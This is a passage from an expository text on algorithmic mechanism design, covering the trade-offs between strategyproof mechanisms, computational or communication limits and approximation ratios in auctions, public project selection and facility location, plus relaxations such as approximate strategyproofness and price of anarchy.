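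Suppose a council of $n$ members chooses between a park, a school and a road, and each member values each project between 0 and 1. If one member is a dictator, that member might value the school at 1 and the park at 0.99, while everyone else values the park at 1 and the school at 0. The dictator then picks the school, for a total value of 1, although the park would be worth almost $n$. To avoid having a dictator, the council could rule out the road in advance and take a majority vote on the other two. But if everyone values the road at 1 and the other projects at almost nothing, the road's total value can be arbitrarily many times that of the winner. With payments, the council could use the VCG mechanism, which always picks the project with the highest total value.

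Without payments, a useful ratio therefore requires structured preferences, though deterministic peer selection shows that structure alone does not guarantee one. Small differences in what the designer knows can also matter. A designer who knows which goods are being divided can split each one equally, which is strategyproof and gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of the total by their own valuation. But if the good is a cake whose quality varies from place to place in a way that only the agents know, the designer cannot tell which pieces to split. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (2023) reports Tao's proof that no deterministic strategyproof rule can always give each of two agents at least half of such a cake by their own valuation. The paper restores the $1/n$ guarantee for any number of agents by requiring only that honesty be best on average for an agent whose beliefs about the others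 favour no part of the cake.

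## When limits on computing and the need for honesty apply together

When payments are allowed and the goal is the highest total value, the VCG mechanism gets the optimum from honest agents, so $R = 1$. Suppose the optimum is NP-hard to compute, but a fast algorithm comes close to it if the agents are honest. For scheduling on related machines, a fast strategyproof mechanism comes about as close. For other problems, requiring both speed and strategyproofness causes a far larger loss than requiring either alone.

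### Choosing k projects out of m

Suppose a city can afford $k$ of $m$ proposed projects, and each resident has a private value for every possible selection. These valuations are *submodular*, meaning they have diminishing returns: a project never adds more value to a large selection than to a smaller one contained in it. For example, a second swimming pool is worth less than the first. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008) introduced this problem in *On the hardness of being truthful* to study honesty and computing time together.

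If residents are honest, the city can choose greedily, always adding the project that raises the total value most. At any point, adding all $k$ projects of the best selection would close the gap to the optimum, so by diminishing returns at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction

$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k<\frac1e$$

of the optimum. The ratio is therefore at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58. Buchfuhrer (2011), in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio unless P = NP.

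With unlimited computing, the VCG mechanism achieves a ratio of 1. But Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no deterministic mechanism that is both strategyproof and fast can guarantee a ratio of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, where $m$ is the number of projects. A known mechanism achieves about $\sqrt m$, which is 100 for 10,000 projects.

The proof begins by describing all deterministic strategyproof mechanisms for this problem. Each always picks the selection with the highest total value from a fixed range. It may also give residents different weights and add fixed bonuses to some selections, but we can ignore these here. The question is then how large the range must be.

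Suppose a city can afford 2,000 of a million projects, and only 2,000 projects, drawn at random, have any value, each worth 1 to one resident. The optimum is 2,000. A selection fixed before the draw contains only 4 of the valuable projects on average, which gives a ratio of 500. The chance that it contains 40 or more is below 1 in $10^{25}$. A mechanism that guarantees a ratio of 50 must have a selection with at least 40 valuable projects for every possible draw, so its range must contain more than $10^{25}$ selections. In general, to keep the ratio below $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, where $m$ is the number of projects, the range must grow exponentially with some power of $m$.

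A range this large must include every combination of some smaller group of projects. For example, if the city chooses two projects out of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, the range $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,C\}$, $\{B,D\}$, $\{C,D\}$ includes every combination of $A$ and $B$: both, only $A$, only $B$, and neither. The Sauer-Shelah lemma guarantees such a group of at least $m^\alpha$ projects, for some fixed $\alpha>0$.

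Choosing the best selection now requires solving an NP-hard problem on that group. Buchfuhrer uses vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network. Each project in the group represents a point. For each link, two residents each want at least one of the projects at its ends. Each project outside the group has one resident who wants only that project. Leaving a link uncovered loses 2, while adding a point to cover it displaces an outside project worth 1. The best selection is therefore a smallest vertex cover, with the remaining places filled by outside projects. Since the range includes every combination of the group, the mechanism has to find this cover.

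If residents were honest, the city could accept a cover that is nearly the smallest. A strategyproof mechanism cannot choose such a cover when its range contains a better one, because some resident could then gain by lying. The designer must either keep the range small and miss good covers, or make it large and solve an NP-hard problem exactly.

The Sauer-Shelah lemma does not give a way to find the group. The argument therefore turns a fast mechanism into an algorithm for vertex cover that needs a hint for each input size, namely which projects form the group. The result holds unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm with such hints (NP ⊆ P/poly). Assuming NP ⊄ P/poly is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

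### Small changes to the problem

The loss is much smaller when residents have simpler preferences. Suppose each resident wants at most two projects and gets a value of 1 if the city builds one or both. The city can ask residents to vote for the projects they want, and build the $k$ projects with the most votes. Residents can never gain by voting for a project they don't want or by not voting for one they do. The chosen projects receive at least as many votes as those in the best selection, and each satisfied resident casts at most two votes, so the ratio is at most 2. This rule doesn't optimize over a range, and Buchfuhrer shows that mechanisms that do cannot guarantee a ratio of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ even for these residents, unless NP ⊆ P/poly.

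The bound near $\sqrt m$ can also hold with only one agent. Buchfuhrer considers an agent whose value is proportional to the number of people that the chosen projects reach. The mechanism and the agent have the same objective, but the mechanism has to work from the reported valuation, and finding the best selection is NP-hard. If the mechanism used the greedy algorithm, some false report might lead it to a better selection. The agent could not find that report in any reasonable time either, but strategyproofness requires that no false report benefit the agent, however hard it is to find.

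Buchfuhrer objects to limiting the mechanism's computing power but not the agents'. In an alternative model, the mechanism can ask agents to solve some of the optimization problems that arise from their own valuations. The problem then becomes easy with one agent, but with two it remains hard to approximate with a strategyproof mechanism.

Permission to build fewer than $k$ projects matters when a mechanism must be both fast and strategyproof, although it is useless when residents are honest, since another project never lowers the total value. With this permission, *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011) gives a polynomial-time mechanism that is strategyproof in expectation and achieves a ratio of $e/(e-1)$ for a broad class of submodular valuations. This class includes *coverage valuations*, which count the people that the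 chosen projects reach. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) proves that if the city must build exactly $k$ projects, no such mechanism has a constant ratio for coverage valuations unless NP ⊆ P/poly.

### Auctions with diminishing returns

In an auction of $m$ different goods to bidders with submodular valuations, a polynomial-time algorithm by Vondrák also achieves an approximation ratio of $e/(e-1)$ if the bidders are honest. Describing all strategyproof mechanisms is much harder here than for public projects, because each bidder cares only about their own bundle, which allows many mechanisms that are not VCG-based.

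Dobzinski (2010), in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, avoids the need for such a description by looking at one bidder at a time. Once the other bidders' reports are fixed, a strategyproof auction amounts to a menu of the bundles the bidder could get, each with a price that doesn't depend on the bidder's own report. The auction must give the bidder the bundle with the highest value minus price.

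If the auction has a good approximation ratio, then for some reports by the other bidders, the menu of bundles and prices offered to a bidder contains exponentially many bundles of the same size at almost the same price, and any larger bundle costs noticeably more. The bidder might value these same-size bundles equally, apart from a tiny bonus for one. The bonus hardly affects the total value, so an auction with honest bidders could ignore it, but a strategyproof auction has to find the bundle with the bonus because otherwise the bidder could gain by lying.

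Dobzinski assumes that the auction learns about valuations through *value queries*, each of which asks a bidder what one bundle is worth to them. Finding the bonus then takes exponentially many queries, so no universally strategyproof auction can guarantee an approximation ratio of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ with only polynomially many. This result is unconditional because it bounds the number of queries and does not depend on how hard the calculations are.

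Dobzinski and Vondrák show that the bound remains even if a bidder can describe the whole valuation in a short message instead of revealing it slowly through questions. They use valuations in which the bonus goes to bundles that correspond to solutions of a logical formula. Checking whether a bundle earns the bonus is quick, but finding such a bundle from the description is NP-hard.

For deterministic mechanisms, the bound of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ then holds unless NP = RP, which would mean fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP. For mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation, no single constant ratio is possible for all numbers of bidders unless NP ⊆ P/poly. As with related machines, these results must be conditional, because the exact mechanism would be fast if P = NP.

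Both arguments use bidders who could not find their favourite bundle at given prices in polynomial time. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, regard this as a weakness of the computational model. If bidders can answer *demand queries*, which ask what they would buy at given prices, some randomized auctions do much better than these bounds seem to allow.

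### Counting messages instead of computing steps

Another approach is to give everyone unlimited computing power and limit only the number of bits that the bidders and the auctioneer exchange. The limit matters because a whole valuation, with a value for every bundle, is too long to send. Lower bounds in this model are unconditional, and they also apply to auctions that use demand queries.

Researchers usually compare five classes of valuations, each of which contains the next:

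- *General* valuations only require that extra goods never reduce a bundle's value.
- *Subadditive* valuations never make two bundles worth more together than separately.
- *XOS* valuations are the maximum of several additive ones. For example, a firm might have several possible uses for the goods, each with its own value for every good, and choose the best use for the bundle it wins.
- Submodular valuations have diminishing returns.
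- *Gross substitutes* valuations add a condition on demand: raising the prices of some goods never makes the bidder drop a good whose price has stayed the same.

For gross substitutes, polynomial communication is enough to find the best allocation, so VCG is both strategyproof and optimal. For general valuations, polynomial communication cannot guarantee a ratio better than about $\sqrt m$, even if bidders are honest. For classes of valuations between these two, it can guarantee a ratio of 2 or less if bidders are honest, but the best known deterministic strategyproof auctions have ratios that grow as $\sqrt{m/\log m}$. It is still unclear how much of this gap is unavoidable.

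In 2020, Assadi and colleagues proved the first unavoidable gap between strategyproof auctions and algorithms that assume honest bidders. With two XOS bidders and polynomial communication, no deterministic strategyproof auction can have an approximation ratio below 240/179 (about 1.341), while a ratio of 4/3 is achievable if the bidders are honest. The gap is tiny, and the proof technique works only for two bidders.

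In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap with three bidders. Suppose two subadditive bidders could get a total value of 1 from the goods, but an auction using polynomial communication finds only allocations worth 1/2 to them. A third bidder wants one particular bundle, and the auction has to set its price $p$ based on the other two bidders' reports.

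If the third bidder's value is just above $p$, this bidder buys the bundle. The remaining goods may then be nearly worthless to the other two, so the total is about $p$ when 1 was possible. If the value is just below $p$, the third bidder buys nothing. The other two might have got a value of 1 from the remaining goods alone, so the total is at most 1/2 when $1+p$ was possible. The auction cannot tell in advance which situation applies. The best price makes the two fractions equal:

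$$p=\frac{1/2}{1+p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt3-1}{2}\approx0.366 .$$

Therefore, no such auction can have a ratio below $1/0.366$, or about 2.73, while honest bidders can achieve a ratio of 2. The full proof hides the bundle so that the bidders cannot simply discuss it.

This gap persists as long as the number of bidders grows no faster than the logarithm of $m$. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) show in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* that when the number grows faster, the problem becomes harder for honest bidders too. The best ratio for honest bidders approaches 3, so a lower bound of 2.73 for strategyproof auctions no longer proves a gap.

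### Honesty in an auction with several rounds

When all agents report at once, an honest report is best whatever the others report. In an auction with several rounds, the others can also react to what an agent has said. Suppose Alice announces her bid before Bob in a second-price auction for an item worth \$2 million to her. Bob plans to bid \$1.99 million if she bids \$2 million, and nothing if she bids \$1 million. Alice then does better by bidding \$1 million and getting the item free.

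An honest Bob would never behave like this, because his bid would depend only on his own value. Alice could not then gain by lying, whatever Bob's value. Honesty is therefore an *ex-post equilibrium*, meaning that it is best for each bidder as long as the others act honestly for some valuation. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is best however the others behave, including when they react as Bob does. The communication bounds above concern honesty as an ex-post equilibrium. Sealed bids would make honesty dominant, but in a combinatorial auction each bid might have to contain an entire valuation.

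*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) proves that requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, rather than only an equilibrium, can greatly worsen the approximation ratio. The bounds apply to deterministic auctions that use polynomial communication, never pay bidders, and never leave an honest bidder with a loss. For gross substitutes, VCG is optimal under equilibrium honesty, but under dominant-strategy honesty the ratio must grow at least as fast as $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$.

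The table shows the best known ratios for polynomial communication, omitting constant factors from the entries that grow with $m$. The last column gives lower bounds, and the one for general valuations is also achievable.

| Valuations | Honest bidders | Equilibrium honesty, deterministic | Equilibrium honesty, randomized | Dominant strategies, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\sqrt m$ | $m/\log m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $m/\log m$ |
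| Subadditive | 2 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | a power of $\log\log m$ | at least $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\log\log m$ | at least $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| Submodular | between 1.23 and 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\log\log m$ | at least $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | at least $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |

The proof builds on the problem Bob creates for Alice. Suppose Alice's first message can be $X$ or $Y$, and Bob can respond kindly to $Y$ and harshly to $X$. Alice might then prefer to send $Y$ even when she should send $X$. The auction can prevent this only by guaranteeing her a good outcome after $X$ whatever Bob does, or by making Bob commit before he hears her message. Either way, it can make little use of later rounds. Qiu shows that a good auction of this kind would yield a good one-round procedure, in which everyone sends one message at the same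 time.

One round is not enough for some inputs. Qiu divides the bidders into groups, and most of the value comes from giving each group's special bundle to the one member who wants it. Each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles and cannot tell which one is special. Identifying it requires comparing information from different groups. A short message cannot cover the whole list, so the auctioneer has to guess who should get the bundle.

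These bounds describe growth for very large $m$. The proof rules out ratios up to about $(m/\log m)^{1/7}/800$ for gross substitutes, which exceeds 1 only when there are more than $10^{20}$ goods. A separate result shows that, for two bidders, even randomizing over dominant-strategy auctions cannot guarantee a ratio of 1.0001 with polynomial communication. Qiu gives such a randomized auction for two submodular bidders with a ratio of $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, about 1.618. Previously, no strategyproof auction with polynomial communication was known to achieve a ratio below 2 in this case.

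The largest open question is whether, with many bidders, deterministic auctions that make honesty an equilibrium must do worse than auctions that can assume honesty. Nobody has proved that they must for general, subadditive, XOS or submodular valuations. For general valuations, Qiu points out that a ratio of $m/\log m$ is the best possible under any one of four further restrictions: honesty is a dominant strategy, the auction optimizes over a fixed range, it uses only value queries, or it runs in polynomial time.

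### Turning fractions into lotteries

Lavi and Swamy found a general way to convert certain approximation algorithms into mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation, with the same ratio. The conversion starts with a version of the problem in which the mechanism may allocate fractions of bundles. A linear program finds the exact optimum of this version, so VCG payments make the fractional mechanism strategyproof.

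The mechanism then divides all the fractions and payments by the algorithm's ratio $\alpha$. It draws a whole allocation from a lottery in which each bidder's probability of getting each bundle equals the reduced fraction. Lavi and Swamy use the approximation algorithm to construct this lottery. Every bidder's expected utility is $1/\alpha$ times what it was with fractions, so the same reports remain best.

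For example, three bidders each value a different pair of the goods $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 1. Only one can win, but a fractional allocation can give each bidder half of their pair, for a total value of 1.5. Dividing by $\alpha=1.5$ leaves each with a 1/3 probability of winning, so the mechanism picks one of the three at random. The VCG payments are zero. If one bidder falsely claims a value of 10, the fractional optimum gives that bidder the whole pair at a price of 1. After the division, the bidder wins with probability 2/3 and pays 2/3 on average, so the false claim reduces the bidder's expected utility from 1/3 to zero.

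The algorithm must come within a factor of $\alpha$ of the fractional optimum for arbitrary values. For general valuations, the conversion achieves about $\sqrt m$, which matches what is possible with honest bidders. The conversion does no better for submodular valuations, because the algorithms with a ratio of 1.58 rely on diminishing returns.

### Posted prices

Auctions with much smaller ratios use posted prices. The seller sets a price for each good, and buyers come one at a time and buy whatever they like best from the goods that are left. A buyer's report doesn't affect the prices that buyer faces, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

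To see how well this can work, take a single good and buyers whose values come from known, independent distributions. Let $E$ be the expected highest value, set the price at $p=E/2$, and let $q$ be the probability that the good sells. The expected revenue is $qp$. Each buyer finds the good still available with probability at least $1-q$ and gains any excess of their value over $p$, so the buyers' expected gains add up to at least $(1-q)(E-p)$. Since $E-p=p$, the expected total value is at least

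$$qp+(1-q)p=p=\frac E2 .$$

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier extended this guarantee to many goods and XOS buyers by pricing each good at half its expected contribution to the best allocation. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) shows that a seller who doesn't know the distributions can achieve a ratio of $2+\varepsilon$ with about $\log\log m$ samples from each.

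The factor of 2 comes from serving buyers in a fixed order. Suppose the first buyer values a good at 1, and the second values it at 100 with probability 1% and otherwise at 0. Any rule that must decide about the first buyer before seeing the second buyer's value gets an expected value of 1, while the expected highest value is 1.99. This gap would exist even if both buyers were honest.

Rubinstein and Singla's auction uses no information about distributions. It serves XOS buyers in random order, is universally strategyproof, and achieves a ratio proportional to $\log\log m$. The first auction of this kind, from 2005, had a ratio of about $\sqrt m$, and six further improvements brought it down to $(\log\log m)^2$ by 2021. For a million goods, $\sqrt m$ is 1,000 and $\log\log m$ is about 4 with logarithms to base 2, although both leave out constant factors. It is still unknown whether a constant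 ratio is possible. Rubinstein and Singla's auction requires demand queries and randomization, so it doesn't contradict Dobzinski's bound for value queries or Qiu's bounds for deterministic auctions.

### Converting any algorithm, and the limits of doing so

If honesty only has to be best on average, a designer who knows the distributions of the agents' private information can turn any algorithm that aims to maximize total value into a mechanism that meets this requirement, without knowing how the algorithm works. Hartline and Lucier showed this in 2010 for agents whose private information is a single number.

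Suppose a bidder's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Averaged over the other bidders' reports, the algorithm gives the bidder the good 60% of the time at a value of 1, but only 20% of the time at a value of 2. No payments can make this strategyproof, because the chance of winning falls as the value rises. The conversion ignores the bidder's report and gives the algorithm a fresh random draw from the same distribution. The bidder then wins 40% of the time at either value, so they gain nothing by lying. The other bidders face the same odds as before, because the distribution of the algorithm's inputs hasn't changed. The bidder's expected value from the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

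But the outcome gets worse for a bidder with a value of 1, whose chance of winning drops from 60% to 40%. The conversion preserves the average result, but not necessarily the worst-case ratio. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved in 2012 that this problem affects any conversion that can use the algorithm only by running it on inputs of its choice. If the resulting mechanism must be strategyproof in expectation whatever the others report, then for some algorithms the worst-case ratio rises by a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size.

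They also proved that, for the makespan, no general method of converting algorithms into honest mechanisms preserves even average performance, even if honesty only has to be each participant's best choice on average. Replacing reports with random draws limits each machine's average load, but the makespan depends on the largest load.

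## Keeping the optimum and giving up honesty instead

When requiring honesty would rule out the optimal outcome, a designer can instead keep the optimal rule and accept that some agents will lie. The town could still build its library halfway between the outermost reported locations. Whether this is wise depends on what people report, because the rule finds the best site for the reported locations, which may differ from the true ones.

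### The midpoint rule when residents lie

Suppose the street runs from 0 to 3 and two residents live at 0 and 1. If both are honest, the library goes to 0.5 and each walks 0.5. But the resident at 1 can report 2, which moves the library to 1. The resident at 0 cannot move it back, because there is no address below 0 and any higher report would move it further away. Neither resident can now gain by changing their report alone, so the reports form a *Nash equilibrium*. The longest walk is 1, twice the optimum. The rule that is optimal under honest reports therefore has a ratio of 2 here, the same as the guarantee of always building at the leftmost report, and worse than the 3/2 of the strategyproof lottery over three sites.

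With two residents on this street, every equilibrium puts the library at the point between their homes closest to 1.5. For example, if they live at 1 and 2, they report 0 and 3. The town could choose the same point by taking the median of the two reported locations and a phantom report at 1.5. This is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules, so the town could get the same result from honest reports. The revelation principle does not guarantee this, because it covers only dominant strategies, and the best lie here depends on the other report. On a street without ends there would be no equilibrium, because each resident would answer the other's exaggeration with a larger one.

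The midpoint rule is "often heralded as a hallmark of fairness", according to *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021), because it makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. But in the equilibrium above, one resident walks the whole distance and the other doesn't walk at all. Changing the objective doesn't necessarily help. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023) studies the rule that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities. With two agents, this rule also picks the midpoint, so the same lie works.

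### What else honesty is worth

The midpoint rule at least has an equilibrium that is easy to find. To show how unpredictable play can become, Nisan and Ronen use the auction that sells to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Once Alice bids just below Bob, Bob gains by bidding just below Alice, and so on. If Bob expects Alice to underbid him and bids \$0.9 million, but Alice stays at \$2 million, Carol wins because her honest bid of \$1 million is the second-highest, and the outcome is worth half of the optimum. No bidder has a dominant strategy, so the result depends on what the bidders believe about one another, how much risk they accept and how sophisticated they are.

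*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) lists further benefits of strategyproofness. Participants don't have to guess what others will do, the designer can give everyone the same simple advice, and researchers can treat the reports as real preferences when they evaluate or adjust the mechanism. Public officials also cited fairness when they replaced a school assignment system that rewarded families for gaming their applications.

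But strategyproofness is also so strict that a mechanism fails if one agent could gain even a trivial amount on one occasion. Lubin and Parkes point out that few mechanisms in use are strategyproof. For example, search engines sell advertising space and the US Treasury sells debt through auctions in which bidders can sometimes gain by misreporting.

### When the gain from lying is small

The most direct way to relax the requirement is to limit how much an agent can gain. For true valuations $v$, agent $i$'s *regret* is

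$$\max_{v_i'}\;\big[\,u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\,\big],$$

the difference between the utility from the best lie and the utility from honesty. A mechanism is *approximately strategyproof* if the regret never exceeds some small amount $\varepsilon$.

The midpoint rule does badly on this measure. If all the other residents live at 0, a resident at 1.5 can report 3 and bring the library 0.75 closer, a quarter of the length of the street, however many residents there are. If the town instead wants to minimize the sum of squared distances, it can build at the average of the reports. With 1,000 residents on a street of 3 kilometres, one false report then moves the library by at most 3 metres.

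Lubin and Parkes suggest comparing the regret with the cost of lying, which can include gathering information about others, working out the best lie, and a bad conscience. An agent stays honest if this cost is higher than the regret. Approximate strategyproofness depends on the cost being higher, because many tiny lies can add up. Suppose 700 of the residents live at 1 and 300 at 2, so the average is 1.3. If lying costs nothing, there is an equilibrium in which the 300 all report 3, and the 700 report locations near 0 that bring the average to exactly 1. The sum of squared distances is then 300 instead of 210, although no resident alone could have moved the library more than a few metres.

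The regret formula also makes the strong assumption that agents know everyone else's reports. An alternative is to calculate an agent's expected gain from a lie it chooses when it knows only how likely various reports are. This gain is never larger than the expected regret. A designer can also require only that regret be negligible in, say, 75% of cases. Lubin and Parkes consider it too crude to count only the cases in which an agent gains by lying, though such counts can help explain why some mechanisms are in use.

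Approximate strategyproofness is most attractive where exact strategyproofness makes the outcome much worse and lying is difficult. In the kidney exchange simulations, for example, the mechanism that hospitals could occasionally exploit arranged more transplants than the strategyproof one, but only if hospitals did not exploit it.

### Large markets

In a large market, one agent may have almost no influence on prices. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) builds on this by defining a mechanism as *strategyproof in the large* if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, an agent's expected gain from lying is at most $\varepsilon$ once there are enough agents. The agent does not know the others' reports and regards them as independent draws from one distribution.

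Suppose the Treasury sells two identical bonds at a uniform price equal to the highest losing bid. A bidder values the first bond at 10 and the second at 9, and a rival bids 7 for one bond. If the bidder is honest, they win both bonds at 7 each and gain 5. If they bid for only one, the rival wins the other, the price falls to zero, and the bidder gains 10. But with thousands of bids close to 7, withholding the second bid would hardly lower the price, and the bidder would lose a profit of about 2 on the second bond. The uniform-price auction is therefore strategyproof in the large. An auction in which winners pay their own bids is not, because a bidder with a value of 10 should bid just above 7 however many others take part.

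This relaxation is useful for assigning university courses. If students take turns choosing all their courses in random order, they have no reason to lie, but early students can take every popular course. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, explain that this strategyproof rule is neither efficient nor envy-free in terms of the lotteries students face. Their alternative gives students random budgets of tokens and sets prices for the courses. It is efficient and envy-free in those terms, but it is strategyproof only in the large, and courses may end up slightly over capacity.

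They also criticize the definition because, even if each agent's expected gain is tiny, there may be no finite market in which honesty is a dominant strategy for a positive fraction of agents. They propose *uniform strategyproofness*, which requires the probability that honesty is a dominant strategy for all agents to approach 1 as the market grows. A second version of their mechanism achieves this by rounding the overall distribution of preferences to a point on a random grid before setting the prices, so that one student's report rarely changes any price. A coarser grid makes such changes rarer, but the prices fit the students' preferences less well.

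Both definitions describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit. Neither says whether 500 students are enough.

### Mechanisms built on differential privacy

A designer can also limit each agent's influence deliberately. *Differential privacy* began as a way to publish statistics without exposing any individual's data. It requires that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. McSherry and Talwar noticed that this also weakens the incentive to lie. Their *exponential mechanism* chooses outcome $s$ with probability proportional to

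$$e^{\,\varepsilon n F(s)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $F(s)$, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the outcome according to the reports. If one report can change $F(s)$ by at most $1/n$, the mechanism is differentially private. With utilities between 0 and 1, no lie can then gain an agent more than $2\varepsilon$. When $n$ is large, the best outcomes are still by far the most likely.

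Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that every report, honest or not, is then almost equally good for the agent. Lying can even be a dominant strategy. Suppose a software seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between prices of 0.5 and 1, and every buyer values the program at 1.1. Claiming a value of 0.6 always makes the lower price a little more likely, so every buyer should do it. The seller will then probably charge 0.5 and earn half of what a price of 1 would have brought in.

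Nissim and colleagues restore honesty with a second lottery. With a small probability $q$, the mechanism ignores the reports, picks an outcome at random, and makes each agent act as if their report were true. For example, a town might be placing two libraries on a street of length 1 with addresses at multiples of $1/m$. In the second lottery, it builds them at a random pair of neighbouring addresses, and residents must use the library closest to their reported home. For any lie, at least one pair forces the liar to walk $1/m$ further, and the lottery picks that pair with probability $1/m$, so the expected loss from lying is at least $q/m^2$. If this is at least $2\varepsilon$, honesty is strictly best, whatever the others report.

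The mechanism is thus strategyproof in expectation, and the average walk exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. But the bound on this excess is useful only for very large populations. With 11 addresses and a million residents, it is about 0.22, while two libraries at well-chosen fixed sites would keep everyone within 0.3 without asking them anything. With 100 million residents, the bound falls to about 0.025.

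For two libraries, the best ratio proved for a strategyproof lottery is 3.519, however many residents there are. The private mechanism does better if the population is very large and the optimal average walk is not close to zero. It assumes that the town can dictate which library people use and that residents respond to differences of a fraction of a percent. It also requires an objective that no single agent can change much, which excludes the maximum cost. If everyone lives at 0 and one resident moves to 1, the maximum cost of a library at 0 rises from 0 to 1.

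### Bounding the damage at equilibrium

None of these approaches is needed if the outcome is good even when people lie. The *price of anarchy*, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the worst-case ratio of the optimal total value to the total value at an equilibrium. It serves as the approximation ratio for mechanisms whose agents behave strategically.

When one item is auctioned and the winner pays their own bid, every bidder should bid less than their value, and someone other than the bidder with the highest value may win. Let $v$ be the highest value and $p$ the winning bid at equilibrium. The bidder with value $v$ could have bid $v/2$ instead. If $p$ is below $v/2$, they would have won the item and gained $v/2$. Their equilibrium utility is therefore at least $v/2-p$, which also holds when $p$ is higher, because utility is never negative. Adding the seller's revenue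 $p$ gives a total value of at least $v/2$, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* describes the general pattern, a *smoothness* proof, which specifies an alternative bid for each bidder and compares utilities plus revenue with the optimum. In the example, the alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) explains that the bound therefore holds even if bidders are uncertain about one another's values and those values are correlated.

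The approach gives its strongest results in auctions of many goods. A seller can auction each good separately and simultaneously, with winners paying their bids. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved a price of anarchy of $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, for this format, as *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) recounts. Their result covers XOS bidders, for whom the best known ratios of strategyproof auctions grow with the number of goods. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009) shows that an auction built on a greedy algorithm with a ratio of $c$ can have a price of anarchy of at most $c+0.58$, even though bidders interested in several bundles have reasons to lie.

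These bounds assume that bidders reach an equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when each must choose dozens of bids at once. Smoothness weakens it by extending the bounds to *coarse correlated equilibria*, which describe bidders who adjust over many auctions until no single fixed bid would have served them better on average. Bidders in a one-off sale have no such chance to learn.

How many people lie matters as well. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026) studies a facility problem in which only $k$ of $n$ agents are willing to lie. For $k<n/2$, the price of anarchy is

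$$\frac{n+2k-2}{n-2k+2},$$

and no rule that treats agents alike and satisfies a monotonicity condition can improve on it. With 10 potential liars among 100 agents, the ratio is about 1.44. Once half of the agents may lie, it grows in proportion to $n$.

To see where 1.44 comes from, suppose that 59 people live in one village and 41 in another, and the facility goes to the village with more reports. Ten people from the larger village claim to live in the smaller one, which wins by 51 to 49. If ties also go to the smaller village, none of the ten can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the total distance is 59/41 times the optimum. But majority vote is strategyproof, and the ten are lying against their own interests. The price of anarchy includes such equilibria, so it can make a mechanism look worse than it is likely to be.

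### Letting agents test their lies

Some designers have hoped that participants won't try to lie if it is NP-hard to work out whether any lie would help. Lubin and Parkes report that this protection is weak for voting, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases, and even random lies succeed with non-negligible probability when voters' preferences are random.

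The second chance mechanism of Nisan and Ronen instead lets agents openly submit the lies they are considering, as appeals. Suppose a bidder values two goods at \$3 million together and \$1 million each, and has noticed that the algorithm often finds better allocations for bidders who claim that a single good is worth nothing to them. With ordinary VCG-based payments, the bidder must decide in advance whether to make this claim, and sometimes it will leave the bidder worse off. With an appeal, the bidder can report the true values and have the mechanism test the false ones too. The mechanism then keeps the better allocation, which the bidder also prefers because of the VCG payments.

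If everyone is honest, the result is at least as good as the one the algorithm would produce by itself, so a designer can use any fast algorithm without weakening its guarantee. This could be a large improvement in auctions of many goods, where fast algorithms often do far better on honest bids than the known strategyproof mechanisms. The method requires payments, and the objective must be to maximize total value.

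It also replaces dominance with a weaker condition, *feasible dominance*, which an action meets if the agent knows of no situation in which another action would be better. Nisan and Ronen prove that any agent who has studied only the algorithm, and not the other agents' possible appeals, has an honest action that is feasibly dominant, provided the time limit for appeals is long enough to try the lies the agent has in mind. An agent who could predict the others' appeals might still gain by misreporting, if the false report led those appeals to better allocations. Nisan and Ronen thought this unlikely but had not tested the mechanism, and they called for experiments to check whether people would be honest.

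## What a worst-case ratio shows and what it leaves out

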